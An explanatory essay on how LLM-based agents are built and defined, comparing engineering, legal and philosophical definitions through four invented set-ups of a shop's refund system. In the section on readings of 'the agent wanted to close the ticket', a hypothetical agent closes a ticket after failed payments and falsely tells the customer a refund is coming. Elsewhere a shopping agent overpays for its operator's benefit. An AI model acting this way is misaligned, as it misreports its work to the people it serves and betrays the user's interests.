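# What makes an LLM-based system an agent: functional definitions and the claims they leave out

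## The parts of an LLM-based agent and the words used for them

An LLM-based agent is a computer system in which a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict text, chooses a series of steps towards some result and other software carries them out. Engineers and officials mostly use the word "agent" for this way of operating, and they leave open whether the system has beliefs, intentions or a mind. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, describes AI agents as systems that take in what is going on around them, act on it partly on their own, and use tools when a particular goal requires it. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, a January 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), refers to systems "capable of planning and taking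 autonomous actions" that affect the real world. The programmer Simon Willison's *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025) says that an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". These descriptions differ on borderline systems, but none of them requires a system to have an inner life to count as an agent.

### Model, tools, harness, environment and goal

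An LLM on its own takes in text and produces text. Developers first train it on a huge number of documents to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), then usually train it further to follow instructions. Such a model can write a good travel itinerary but can't book the flights, because on its own it has no way to act on the world or respond to the resulting changes (Riedl and Desai, 2025, *AI Agents and the Law*).

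A tool is a function, a piece of ordinary code that the model can request by name, such as one that searches the web or makes a payment. The model is given a short text with the tool's name, a description and the inputs the tool accepts. It never runs the code itself and normally never sees it. A 2026 blog post for programmers, *What is an agent?*, separates read tools, which observe something, from write tools, which change something, and notes that most agents have both.

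The software around the model is called the harness, or scaffold. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". The harness assembles the text that goes to the model, picks out any tool request in the output, runs the tool and keeps a record. The model's programming interface is stateless, so nothing carries over from one call to the next unless the harness sends it again. In the simplest case, what people call an agent's memory during a task is a growing transcript that the harness resends in full with each call.

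The model and the system need separate names because the same model can power a plain chat window in one product and be connected to a payment tool in another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Calling a model "an agent" leaves out the rest of the system.

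The environment is whatever the tools can observe or change, including people. The goal is the result the loop works towards, often given as a few sentences of instructions. Willison considered adding "set by a user" to the definition but decided against it, since one LLM can now set the goal for another. In this engineering sense, a goal is a specification that someone or something gives the system. Specifying a goal doesn't guarantee that the system's behaviour will track it when circumstances change, so that has to be tested.

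### One pass through the loop

*What is an agent?* gives a short worked example in which a user asks to delete all the csv files (a common format for tables) in a folder. The model has two tools, one that lists files and one that deletes a file.

1. The harness sends the model the user's request and the descriptions of the two tools.
2. The model puts out a request to run the listing tool.
3. The harness runs it, adds the result to the record (five file names, two of them ending in .csv) and sends everything back to the model.
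4. The model puts out two deletion requests, one for each csv file.
5. The harness deletes the files and returns two confirmations.
6. The model puts out a sentence reporting that it has deleted two files. The output contains no further tool request, so the run ends there.

The sequence "list, select, delete" came from the model's outputs rather than from a programmer, and the deletions depended on what the listing had returned. When engineers say that the model "chose" a tool, they need only mean that, given the record so far, it output a request for that tool rather than another.

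Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* stresses the returned results, which give the system "ground truth" about its progress at each step. If a deletion had failed, the error message would have gone into the next call, and the model could have tried something else. The guide also lists other ways for a run to halt, including a cap on iterations in the harness and a checkpoint where the system waits for a person to respond. A developer can therefore change how independently a system runs without changing the model.

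Researchers write the same loop in a compact notation. In the version of Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, the history $h_1$ holds the task and the first observation, and every turn $t$ adds an action $a_t$ and the observation $o_{t+1}$ that comes back:

$$h_{t+1} = (h_t,\; a_t,\; o_{t+1})$$

The policy $\pi$ is the model, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action given the history. The notation $a \sim \pi$ means that the action is sampled according to those probabilities. The environment returns a new observation after each action, which may also be partly random, and the run lasts at most $T$ turns. The notation includes no beliefs or intentions, but it doesn't rule them out.

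### Training a model to act

A language model is first trained to predict each next token in existing documents. In the usual further training, the model writes one response, a human judgement or an automatic check gives it a score, and the episode ends. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formulates this as a one-step decision problem in which the goal is to maximise the expected score of one response, $\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[r(a)]$.

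Training to act stretches the episode out. The model works through a task over many turns, with tool results coming back in between, and a score arrives when the task is complete, for instance because a program passes its tests. Some set-ups add smaller scores for progress along the way. The training algorithm then adjusts the model so that the kinds of output found in high-scoring runs become more likely. This is reinforcement learning, and the quantity to maximise is now a sum over the whole run $\tau$:

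$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $R$ is the reward (a number, often zero until the end), and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less. An early step that earns no reward itself, such as looking up an order, can still get credit if the run ends well.

Zhu and colleagues measured what such training changes in a small model, Qwen3-4B. They put the versions from before and after training into identical mid-task positions and compared their next steps. The trained model had the better next move in only 42.8% of positions on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid of ice without falling into a hole, and in 46.8% on a multi-turn coding task. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the comparison, the trained model did better in 65.7% and 67.3% of cases, respectively.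 It also finished more often from the same bad position, with completion rates of 51.3% against 38.6% on FrozenLake and 38.5% against 22.9% in coding. Its overall advantage shrank when the researchers allowed few turns, and on some tasks it reversed.

These figures come from one small model on two tasks and may not hold for much larger models. Most of the training's benefit was in recovering from errors and keeping going, which a test of single replies would have missed. The untrained model, run in the same loop, still finished a fair share of the tasks, so a developer can build an agent from a model without this training, though it will probably be a worse agent.

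The literature on these methods often uses grander terms. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says the training turns models from "mere passive responders into proactive agents". The mathematics supports the narrower claim that developers have optimised a policy for the results of whole runs.

### Acting, and acting for someone else

"Agent" has an older ambiguity that causes confusion between lawyers and engineers. It can mean one who acts, or one who acts for another. Computer science mostly uses the first sense. Riedl and Desai, for example, describe an agent as a system that maps what it perceives to actions, in a loop, in accordance with an objective. The law of agency uses the second sense. A person (the principal) agrees that another person (the agent) will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent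 agrees to do so. The agent then owes the principal loyalty and may have to pay for exceeding the authority given.

A program that runs in a loop meets the engineering description without entering into any such relationship. It has not consented to anything, and Riedl and Desai note that the penalties used to discipline human agents do not apply to software. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents under the common law, and quotes an authoritative American restatement of that law, under which a computer program is "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), by Blycha, Myint and colleagues, defines an "AI agent" as any system that uses AI to select and take actions towards a goal without a human approving each one, and a "legal agent" as a person, possibly a company,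 with authority to create legal relations between a principal and third parties.

The separation runs the other way as well. A script that forwards somebody's post acts for its owner and selects nothing.

Companies and public bodies often mix these senses of "agent". Willison (2025) quotes a definition from OpenAI's press material of October 2025, in which an agent is a system that can "do work independently on behalf of the user". NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, likewise refers to agents capable of autonomous actions that function securely on behalf of their users. The phrase "on behalf of" raises the question of whose interests the system serves, which inspecting the loop cannot answer. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopper who wants an item for less than $500. The shopping agent finds it at $450 and $425,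 and buys it at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The system still fits the definition of an agent as tools in a loop, but a human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty.

Chinese has separate words that partly distinguish acting for someone from acting in one's own right. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025), from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, explains that *daili* means a representative or proxy, so *zhineng daili*, "intelligent agent", suggests acting for someone. *Zhinengti*, "intelligent entity", presents the system as an actor in its own right. Usage is inconsistent, however, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, used both terms in one 2024 report, sometimes adding the English word "agent" for clarity. A third term, *zizhu daili*, "autonomous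 agent", combines independence and representation. A translator should check what the system does before reading a legal relationship or a theory of mind into any of these terms.

### Four versions of one customer-service system

The four invented set-ups below illustrate these distinctions. In each, an online shop receives a message from a customer whose kettle arrived broken and who wants a refund.

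| Set-up | What the system does | What settles the next step | Who approves a refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A model answers the one message. It has no tools. | There is only one step. | The system cannot issue refunds. |
| B | A script calls the model once to sort the request and once to draft a reply, then sends the reply. | The script | The system cannot issue refunds. |
| C | A model in a loop can look up orders and issue refunds. | The model's output, turn by turn | A member of staff approves each one. |
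| D | The same as C. | The model's output, turn by turn | Nobody |

In one possible run of C, the model requests the order record, which shows two kettles. It sends the customer a question about whether both are broken. The customer replies that only one is, and the model requests a refund for one kettle. The harness holds that request until an employee approves it, then makes the payment and returns a confirmation, and the model writes to the customer. In D, the harness makes the payment without waiting for approval.

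Both kinds of design are in ordinary use. Anthropic's guide gives sorting customer-service queries as an example of a "workflow", its name for a system whose path the code fixes in advance. It describes customer support with order look-ups and refunds as a natural use for agents. B can also cause harm, because it sends messages that no employee has read, and a wrong promise in one of them could cost the shop money.

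C and D can share the same model, the same instructions and the same tools. One approval step in the harness is all that separates them, so examining the model alone could never tell an assessor which of the two the shop is running. And in all four set-ups the system works for the shop, although it is the customer who does the asking. (Call centres add a trap of their own, since an "agent" there has long been a human employee.)

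### Function, kind and substantive agency

A functional definition of "agent" is based on what a system does, or on the role its parts play, regardless of what the system is made of or whether it has experiences. It relies on facts such as "D looks up orders and issues refunds without approval." An ontological claim is about what kind of thing a system is, for example that it really has intentions, a self or a mind. "D wants to put things right for the customer" is an ontological claim if the speaker means it literally, and shorthand otherwise.

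A substantive account of agency holds that being an agent takes more than the right function. Depending on the account, the further requirement may be real intentions, keeping oneself in existence, or goals of one's own. Someone can hold a substantive account and still use a functional definition at work. Willison does something close to this. In the post where he settles on "tools in a loop", he also writes that humans have agency because they form their own goals and intentions and answer for what they do, and that AI agents, despite the name, can do none of this.

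## Choosing a definition that fits the purpose

Functional definitions disagree, often about ordinary systems. When Willison asked people on Twitter what they meant by "agent", he received 211 definitions, which a language model sorted into 13 groups. Many of the differences are easier to understand once we know what each author needed the word for.

### Five definitions and what their authors wanted from them

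The widest definition in common use comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, which calls an agent "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and as acting on it through actuators. For software, perceiving includes receiving keystrokes and file contents, and acting includes displaying something on a screen. An agent's behaviour is a function $f: P^* \to A$ that maps everything it has perceived so far to an action. Russell and Norvig wanted one frame for designing anything from a vacuum cleaner to an automated taxi, and a wide definition does no harm for that purpose. They call the notion "a tool for analyzing systems" and say it doesn't divide the world into agents and everything else. One could view a pocket calculator as an agent that perceives "2 + 2 =" and displays "4", but this would hardly help anyone understand calculators.

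Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, want a definition that separates agents from other programs. They point out that if all input counts as sensing and all output as acting, every program is an agent. In their own definition, an agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", and its actions affect what it senses later. The agenda can consist of goals that a designer built in. A payroll program isn't an agent, because its output doesn't normally affect its later input and because it runs once and stops. An ordinary spell-checker is excluded for the same reasons, though one that corrects the text as the user types might qualify. A thermostat qualifies, and Franklin and Graesser accept that result. They concede that the class is too large to be useful until people add requirements for their own purposes.

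*Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) surveyed a young field, so it had to describe how researchers already used the word. Under its "weak notion", an agent has four properties: autonomy (it works without direct intervention and has some control over its own actions), social ability, reactivity to changes in the environment, and pro-activeness (it takes the initiative in pursuing goals). Under the "stronger notion", researchers also conceive of the system, or build it, in terms such as belief, intention and obligation. They can design and describe software this way without claiming that it literally believes anything.

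Two of the same writers soon adopted a stricter definition. *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, 1998) requires "flexible" action, which covers responsiveness, initiative and social ability. This requirement excludes thermostats and a small Unix program that shows an icon when email arrives, although both run by themselves. The paper also excludes MYCIN, a famous early expert system, but for a different reason. A user typed in the facts and received advice, so the program had no direct contact with an environment. *Intelligent agents*, Roli's lecture slides on Russell and Norvig's book, does list thermostats as agents, but the disagreement is over the definition and not over how thermostats work.

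The builders' formula, tools run in a loop to achieve a goal, has a more modest purpose. Willison uses it to understand what an engineer means by "I'm building an agent". It doesn't require long-term memory, which a developer can add as further tools. It also covers some systems that few people would think of as agents, such as a chatbot that runs several web searches before recommending a restaurant.

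Finally, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) needed a definition for *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent systems and harnesses. They define an agent as a system that organises five operations around a task: perception, keeping track of state, reasoning and deciding, action, and adapting to feedback. They exclude single model calls, static retrieval systems (which only look up documents) and fixed scripts that don't change course when the observations change. Rules, reinforcement learning or a language model could carry out the operations. The survey uses the model-plus-harness description separately, to explain how developers build such a system from an LLM.

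### The evidence each definition calls for

Most of these definitions concern what a system does when it runs, so an assessor has to watch it or read its logs. "Tools in a loop" mainly describes how a system was built, so reading the harness code is usually enough to tell whether it applies. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* takes a similar approach to a related question, with a method that scores the code coordinating an agent's work without running the agent. This is cheaper and safer than a live trial, but code alone can't show how often a model will use the freedom it has.

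One can also define an agent by its training. This kind of definition is the hardest for outsiders to apply, because the developer holds the training records. It also has a deeper problem, which appears in a phrase many people would accept without question.

### "Trained to act without human intervention"

Suppose a company defines an agent as an AI system trained to act without human intervention. This definition combines two conditions that apply at different times. The first, that the system was trained to act, depends on what the developer did before release. The second, that no human intervenes, depends on the harness and on settings that someone chooses later.

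Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can change how much they supervise it without retraining the model. By default, the user has to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. A definition based on training has to classify the system the same way in both modes, even though a person checks every step in only one of them.

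Conversely, a model with no training for long tasks can run unattended in a loop, as the small model in the previous section did. Guo and colleagues report that developers increasingly train models for long tasks, so training and independence tend to go together in practice. This is probably why the phrase sounds right. But a developer still has to decide to remove the approval step, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues against treating autonomy as an inevitable result of greater capability.

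"Intervention" is also vague. It could mean approving an action beforehand, interrupting it halfway, answering a question or reviewing the result the next morning. In Claude Code, experienced users approved actions less often than newer users but interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Whether they intervened more depends on whether approvals count. In set-up C, the customer who explains that only one kettle is broken changes what the system does next, but few people would call that supervision.

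A definition that excludes any system with human involvement would leave few agents. In a study of agents, Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls from customers' systems and estimated that 73% had a human in the loop in some way. By that estimate, the definition would exclude most of what Anthropic observed. Its model Claude classified the calls from partial information, so the true share could be a good deal higher or lower.

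It is better to describe what the system does and how its model was trained in separate sentences. An assessor can check the claim "As configured, the system carries out refunds without a person approving them." Whether the developer trained the model for long tasks can go in the second sentence, if it matters.

### The definitions applied to the four set-ups

The table applies these definitions to the online shop's four systems, along with the definition from OpenAI's press material that Willison recorded.

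| Definition | A: one reply | B: fixed script | C: loop, refunds need approval | D: loop, no approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig: senses and acts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Franklin and Graesser: acts over time on its own agenda | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Wooldridge and Jennings: weak notion | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Willison: tools in a loop | No | No | Yes | Yes |
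| Guo and colleagues: five operations | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI: does work independently on behalf of the user | Doubtful | Yes | Not for refunds | Yes |
| "Trained to act without human intervention" | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The last row is blank of verdicts because the set-ups say nothing about training.

B causes the most trouble. It runs unattended, so if "agent" means something that works unsupervised, B has a better claim than C, yet its model chooses none of the steps. (The "probably not" in Franklin and Graesser's row is there because a reply may prompt the customer to write again, which would affect the system's later input.)

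Autonomy has two meanings here. Jennings and colleagues define it as acting without direct intervention and controlling one's own actions, though they note that other researchers reserve the word for systems that learn from experience. Russell and Norvig say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of what it perceives. They describe the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow and goes inside to check before pulling it in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, even after dozens of repetitions. Like the wasp, B is unsupervised, and if its replies started bouncing, the script would keep sending them.

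The word "agentic" makes this worse, because Anthropic uses "agentic systems" to cover both workflows and agents. It calls a system like B a "workflow", so in its usage B is agentic but isn't an agent. When a salesperson calls a product "agentic", the buyer should therefore ask what selects the next step.

Only definitions that mention independence or intervention distinguish C from D. C gets a "partly" in the row for Wooldridge and Jennings because its refunds wait for an employee. An engineer can correctly report that both are agents because both run tools in a loop, but a manager couldn't learn from that report which of them can spend money unchecked.

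### Is the word too diluted to use?

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, thinks this kind of confusion has gone too far. Bent compares two papers from the same AI conference that both centre on "agents". One joins several language models in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and the other trains systems by reinforcement learning to play hide-and-seek and find treasure. Companies also use the term differently. The software firm LangChain describes a system that uses an LLM to decide an application's control flow (which step runs next), while the news site VentureBeat described software that can "reason and perform specific business tasks". Bent adds that benchmarks for agents test different components without defining the term, and that one advocacy group's definitions have already reached policy writing.

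This is good evidence that people use the word differently, but weaker evidence of harm, since Bent doesn't point to a replication that failed or a rule that had the wrong effect because of the word. The complaint dates back to at least 1995, when Wooldridge and Jennings warned that "agent" might become a "noise term", though they thought disagreement need not matter while people were building useful things. Research has continued for three decades since without an agreed definition.

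Bent proposes three minimum requirements. An agent must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment. It must pursue goals through several planned steps, adapting them to circumstances. It must also keep a representation of the environment's state between interactions. Systems that meet all three requirements are then graded on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal complexity, temporal coherence (keeping a consistent state over time), learning and autonomy. Scales of agency like this one are useful for comparing systems that already qualify as agents.

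A and B clearly fail the requirements. C and D make lasting changes and take several steps, but their state may not persist between interactions. If the shop deletes the record after each case, that depends on whether an "interaction" is one message or the whole case. Bent treats LLMs with tools as an edge case that qualifies if the environmental impact is "genuine" and the behaviour goes beyond "simple pattern matching". Two careful assessors could easily disagree about how to apply both phrases.

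Bent's examples are also somewhat inconsistent. Bent places old-fashioned expert systems below the threshold partly because they can't learn, although learning isn't one of the three requirements. Yet Bent counts a standard robot vacuum cleaner as an agent while saying that it can't improve through experience.

Bent responds to the objection that a strict definition would stifle research by arguing that grading along several dimensions preserves flexibility, and that researchers can adopt the framework voluntarily as it proves useful. That seems fair, but it also means the framework can't end the ambiguity on its own. The most useful part is the plainer advice that researchers should state which features of an agent they are studying, and benchmark developers should state which they measure. People could follow this without accepting Bent's threshold.

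### The proposal to give up the agent framing

Others would rather rely less on the concept of an agent than repair it. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, argue that thinking in terms of agents leads researchers to model AI on people. An LLM performs a long series of operations on arrays of numbers, and calling some of them "beliefs" or "planning" adds no mathematical detail. Gardner and Baulin call the result an "agentic facade". It could also encourage misplaced trust and blur who is responsible when something goes wrong.

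They distinguish "agentic" systems, which give an impression of autonomous, goal-directed behaviour, from "agential" ones, which produce and maintain themselves. Probably only living things are agential so far. They call tools that give no impression of such behaviour "non-agentic". They propose that researchers study whole systems and their dynamics, the models of the world that systems learn, and the physical materials that do the computing, rather than the agent.

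This may be right as advice about where to look for new kinds of AI, but it helps much less with deciding what to do about D. The shop could learn whether D can refund a kettle while the staff are asleep from a description in terms of goals, tools and permissions, but not from an exact account of D's arithmetic. Gardner and Baulin's category of "agentic" also depends on the impression a system makes, so a designer could move a product out of it by making the interface duller without changing what the product can do. They caution against abandoning agent-based frameworks before there are well-tested alternatives, and they admit that designs without explicit agents might be harder to predict and control.

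A smaller version of their proposal is easy to follow. Someone writing about D can often drop the word "agent" and report that D chooses its own steps and pays out money without approval. The word is hard to avoid only where a contract, benchmark or rule already uses it.

### From a purpose to a published verdict

An assessor should start with the decision that depends on whether a system is called an agent. At the shop, an engineer choosing how to test the systems needs to know whether the model picks later steps based on earlier ones, because errors can compound when it does. C and D are agents for that purpose. The finance manager cares about payments that nobody reviews, so only D counts. The complaints department worries about messages that no employee has read. All four systems can send those, so "agent" is the wrong category for that department and "automated message" would be better.

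The features a definition should require depend on its purpose. Anthropic wanted to count what agents do across thousands of customers, but its records contained individual tool calls that it could not reliably join into sessions. It therefore defined an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that let it take actions, without requiring a loop. This definition fits the data well but would be a poor choice for the shop's finance manager, since C and D both satisfy it. Whether a system really pursues its goal is a further feature, which takes testing to establish.

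The next step is to test the draft definition on difficult cases before applying it to the system in question. Examples from the literature include a thermostat, a payroll program, a spell-checker that corrects as one types, a robot vacuum cleaner, and a chatbot with web search. It also helps to take a clear case and change one feature.

A definition is too wide if it covers systems for which the planned treatment would be absurd. If the shop required a safety review for every agent in Russell and Norvig's sense, it would have to review its calculators. In *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) deliberately leave out mental states and use four conditions: interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and normativity (behaviour guided by goals). They count the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, which is fairly similar to Franklin and Graesser's watchful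 spell-checker, as agentic. They also hold that large models in general meet all four conditions more fully than other kinds of AI, in part because such models produce output without step-by-step guidance. On that reading, even A qualifies. This does little harm in their typology, which ranks systems from non-agentic upwards, but if the company used the definition to decide which systems need extra checks, it would have to check every chat window.

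A definition is too narrow if it excludes a system that poses the same risks as those it covers, often after a trivial change. Suppose the shop applies its safety rules only to systems that act with no human involvement. If someone adds an approval button to D, the rules no longer apply, even if a tired employee clicks it three hundred times a day. Defining an agent as tools in a loop would be too narrow if the worry were false promises to customers, because B could promise free kettles without counting as an agent. The remedy is to find the condition that the excluded system fails to meet and ask whether the definition's purpose requires it. Lawmakers have to be especially careful, because courts will apply their wording to systems that nobody had in mind.

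The definition should then appear next to the verdict, with the configuration and the date. Franklin and Graesser observe that a robot with only visual sensors stops being an agent in a room without light, and changing a system's settings can matter just as much. A usable entry for the shop might read: "D is an agent in the sense that its model chooses each step and uses tools until the task is done. On the date of this review it issued refunds without approval." Writing only "D is an agent" would leave the meaning of "agent" unclear. Willison points out that OpenAI alone has used the word for systems that work independently, for a ChatGPT feature that operates a web browser, and for a programming kit that comes close to tools in a loop.

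## Saying what a system does without saying what it is

The shop's entry for D records that the model chooses each step and that nobody approves the refunds. It leaves open whether D has beliefs or intentions, as do most current definitions of an agent. Van Duijn and colleagues, for instance, define agents as things that perform actions, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt how they act. There are good reasons to define agents only by what they do, although each reason has its limits.

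### Why definitions stop at function

A system's behaviour is easier to check than its mental states. An assessor can read D's logs and count the refunds, but no agreed procedure would show whether D intends anything. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) describes the dispute. Critics hold that a language model's outputs merely fit statistical patterns and can contradict each other from one prompt to the next, so the model has no stable beliefs. Others reply that an accurate internal picture of the world would help a model predict text, so training could produce one as a by-product.

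However, the claims we can check are not exactly the claims about behaviour. "D pursues refunds" is partly a claim about what D would do in situations that haven't come up, so we can't fully check it against logs. Researchers can also test some claims about a model's internals. For example, List cites work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual artificial neurons that reliably encode positions in space and time.

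A functional test also works on systems that are built very differently. If the shop replaced D's model with another company's, the assessor could run the same checks. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, proposes criteria of this general kind. Under these criteria, an agent is interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing state), autonomous (it can change state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it changes state).

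Criteria this general also admit some odd candidates. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca argues that the tentacles of an octopus meet them too, and rejects the view that existing AI systems are agents comparable to humans or other organisms. This is a serious objection if "agent" is supposed to put D in the same class as a whole animal. It matters less to an assessor who only wants to know which systems need supervision and can accept that the criteria also cover tentacles.

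Finally, many practical questions depend on what a system does. Money leaves the shop's account whether or not D meant to send it. Floridi and Sanders apply this approach to ethics and call it "mind-less morality". They set a threshold on things an observer can record, and count an agent as good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. A refund limit would be a simple example of such a threshold.

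Some questions, though, require looking past behaviour. List points out that judges distinguish a premeditated crime from harm done by a sleepwalker, even when the injury is the same. Safety engineers sometimes need to look past behaviour too. If D closes a case too early because an error message was misleading, the shop can rewrite the message. If D does so because its training favoured closed cases, the same fault will probably turn up elsewhere, and one log may not show which explanation is right.

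### Four readings of one sentence

Suppose the shop also gives D a tool for closing tickets (the records of customers' cases). The payment tool returns an error three times. D then closes the ticket and tells the customer that the refund is on its way. A manager writes in the incident report, "The agent wanted to close the ticket."

On a behavioural reading, the manager is using a familiar verb to summarise the log. D took steps that ended with a closed ticket.

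On a predictive reading, the manager means that treating D as though it wanted closed tickets is a good way to predict what it will do. This goes beyond what the log records, since it implies, for example, that D will often close tickets after other kinds of failure and may look for another way to close them if the usual one is blocked.

On a causal reading, something inside D represents the closed ticket as the outcome to reach, and that state made D act as it did. List gives a test for such causes, which applies first to people. A mental state is the "difference-making cause" of an action if the person would not have acted without it, and would also have acted with it in other similar circumstances. The same two conditions can apply to an internal state of D.

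On an experiential reading, wanting to close the ticket felt like something to D, or D's wants matter for their own sake. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) note in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that psychologists who study how people perceive minds often separate agency, such as planning and self-control, from experience, such as pain and pleasure. Crediting a machine with one doesn't automatically mean crediting it with the other.

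Evidence for one reading isn't evidence for the next. If D closed this ticket because of a one-off error, the summary is accurate but the prediction fails. If a programmer wrote a rule into the harness that closes any ticket after three errors, "It wants to close the ticket" would predict the outcome well, even though nothing in the model represented closure.

A functional account can include the causal reading, in which a function is the role that a part plays inside a system, though people often use "functional" to mean "behavioural". List defines beliefs as representations of what things are like, and desires as representations of a state to be achieved, or as rankings of such states. Both definitions concern internal states, and neither mentions experience. Two systems could give the same replies in every test, one by keeping track of each refund and the other by looking up canned answers.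 A purely behavioural definition has to treat them alike, but the definition by Guo and colleagues could separate them because it requires a system to keep track of state. A company that says it uses "agent" in a functional sense could therefore mean the system's behaviour, its internal organisation or both.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of the predictive reading. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) examined systems whose behaviour we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. *True Believers* (1981) set out the method in more detail and compared it with two others.

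From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what a thing is made of to predict what it will do, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that a thing will work as its designer intended. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or chips. That prediction fails if someone fills the clock with liquid helium, and then we have to return to the physical stance.

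The intentional stance is useful when even the design is too complicated to work with. We treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. As a first rule, Dennett assumes the system believes all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. D's job is to settle complaints fairly, and it has received an order record that lists two kettles and a message that one of them is broken. We can predict that it will refund one kettle without knowing anything about the numbers inside the model.

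One objection to the intentional stance is that it can be applied to anything. A lectern, for example, behaves as if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett replies that the stance doesn't help us predict what the lectern will do, because we already knew it would do nothing and chose the beliefs to fit.

A harder objection, which Dennett credits to Robert Nozick, is that the stance may reflect only our own limitations. Imagine Martians who could predict everything humans do by calculating the movements of particles. They would find us as simple as an engineer finds a thermostat. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. They could predict every finger movement a stockbroker makes to order 500 shares of General Motors, but not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order with the same effect on the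 market. He concludes that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it succeeds is an objective matter.

Dennett then concludes that being reliably predictable in this way is "all there is to being a true believer". He calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon" and defends a mild form of realism, though readers often take his conclusion to mean that beliefs are a convenient fiction.

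The essay also separates two empirical claims that matter for D. The first is that descriptions in terms of belief and desire pick out a real pattern in behaviour, which Dennett considers beyond serious doubt for people. The second is that a roughly matching pattern inside the brain produces the behaviour, and Dennett finds the reasons for this good but "not overwhelming". These claims correspond closely to the predictive and causal readings.

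They aren't wholly independent, though. A thermostat's mechanism could just as well control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its "belief" that the room is cold has very little content. Dennett imagines giving it eyes, ears, some geography and the job of buying its own fuel. With each addition its internal organisation has to become more complicated, and it becomes harder to move the device to a different job without changing it inside. Rich and flexible behaviour is therefore some evidence of internal structure, even if it doesn't reveal what that structure is. (Later researchers have turned the predictive idea into formal measures of goal-directedness.)

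### Floridi and Sanders's levels of abstraction

Two people can watch the same system and disagree about whether it is an agent because they are recording different things. *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) describes what an observer records as a level of abstraction, which is a finite, non-empty set of observables. Each observable is a variable with a fixed set of possible values, together with a statement of which feature of the system it represents. For a traffic light in Rome, one observable with the values red, amber and green may be enough. In Oxford, red and amber also appear together, so the observer needs a fourth value. Someone who has to build the light needs wavelengths.

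Their criteria for agency can be applied only at a stated level. A stone watched for ten seconds from ten metres away is not interactive, but over a long period it interacts with its environment by eroding. Learning software looks adaptable to a user who sees only how it interacts with its environment. Someone who reads the code sees it following fixed rules, so at that level it isn't adaptable and therefore isn't an agent.

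D gives different results in much the same way. We could describe it at either of these levels:

$$L_{\text{customer}} = \{\text{message},\ \text{refund},\ \text{reply}\}$$

$$L_{\text{engineer}} = \{\text{input to each model call},\ \text{output of each call},\ \text{model weights}\}$$

At the customer's level, D looks autonomous because one message can lead to a refund and then a reply without further prompting. It also looks adaptable if it treats a second complaint differently after reading about the first. An engineer sees that the harness triggers every model call and that the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, stay the same. On that description, D is neither autonomous nor adaptable in Floridi and Sanders's sense. Both observers are right about what they recorded. An assessor who applies van Duijn and colleagues' definition faces the same choice, because whether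 D "adapts" depends on whether the growing transcript counts as part of D or as input to it.

Floridi and Sanders argue that we can still compare levels by how well they fit together, how fully they use the data, and how well they meet the needs of the explanation. A list of model weights would be a poor choice for the finance manager, who wants to know whether D will pay out overnight.

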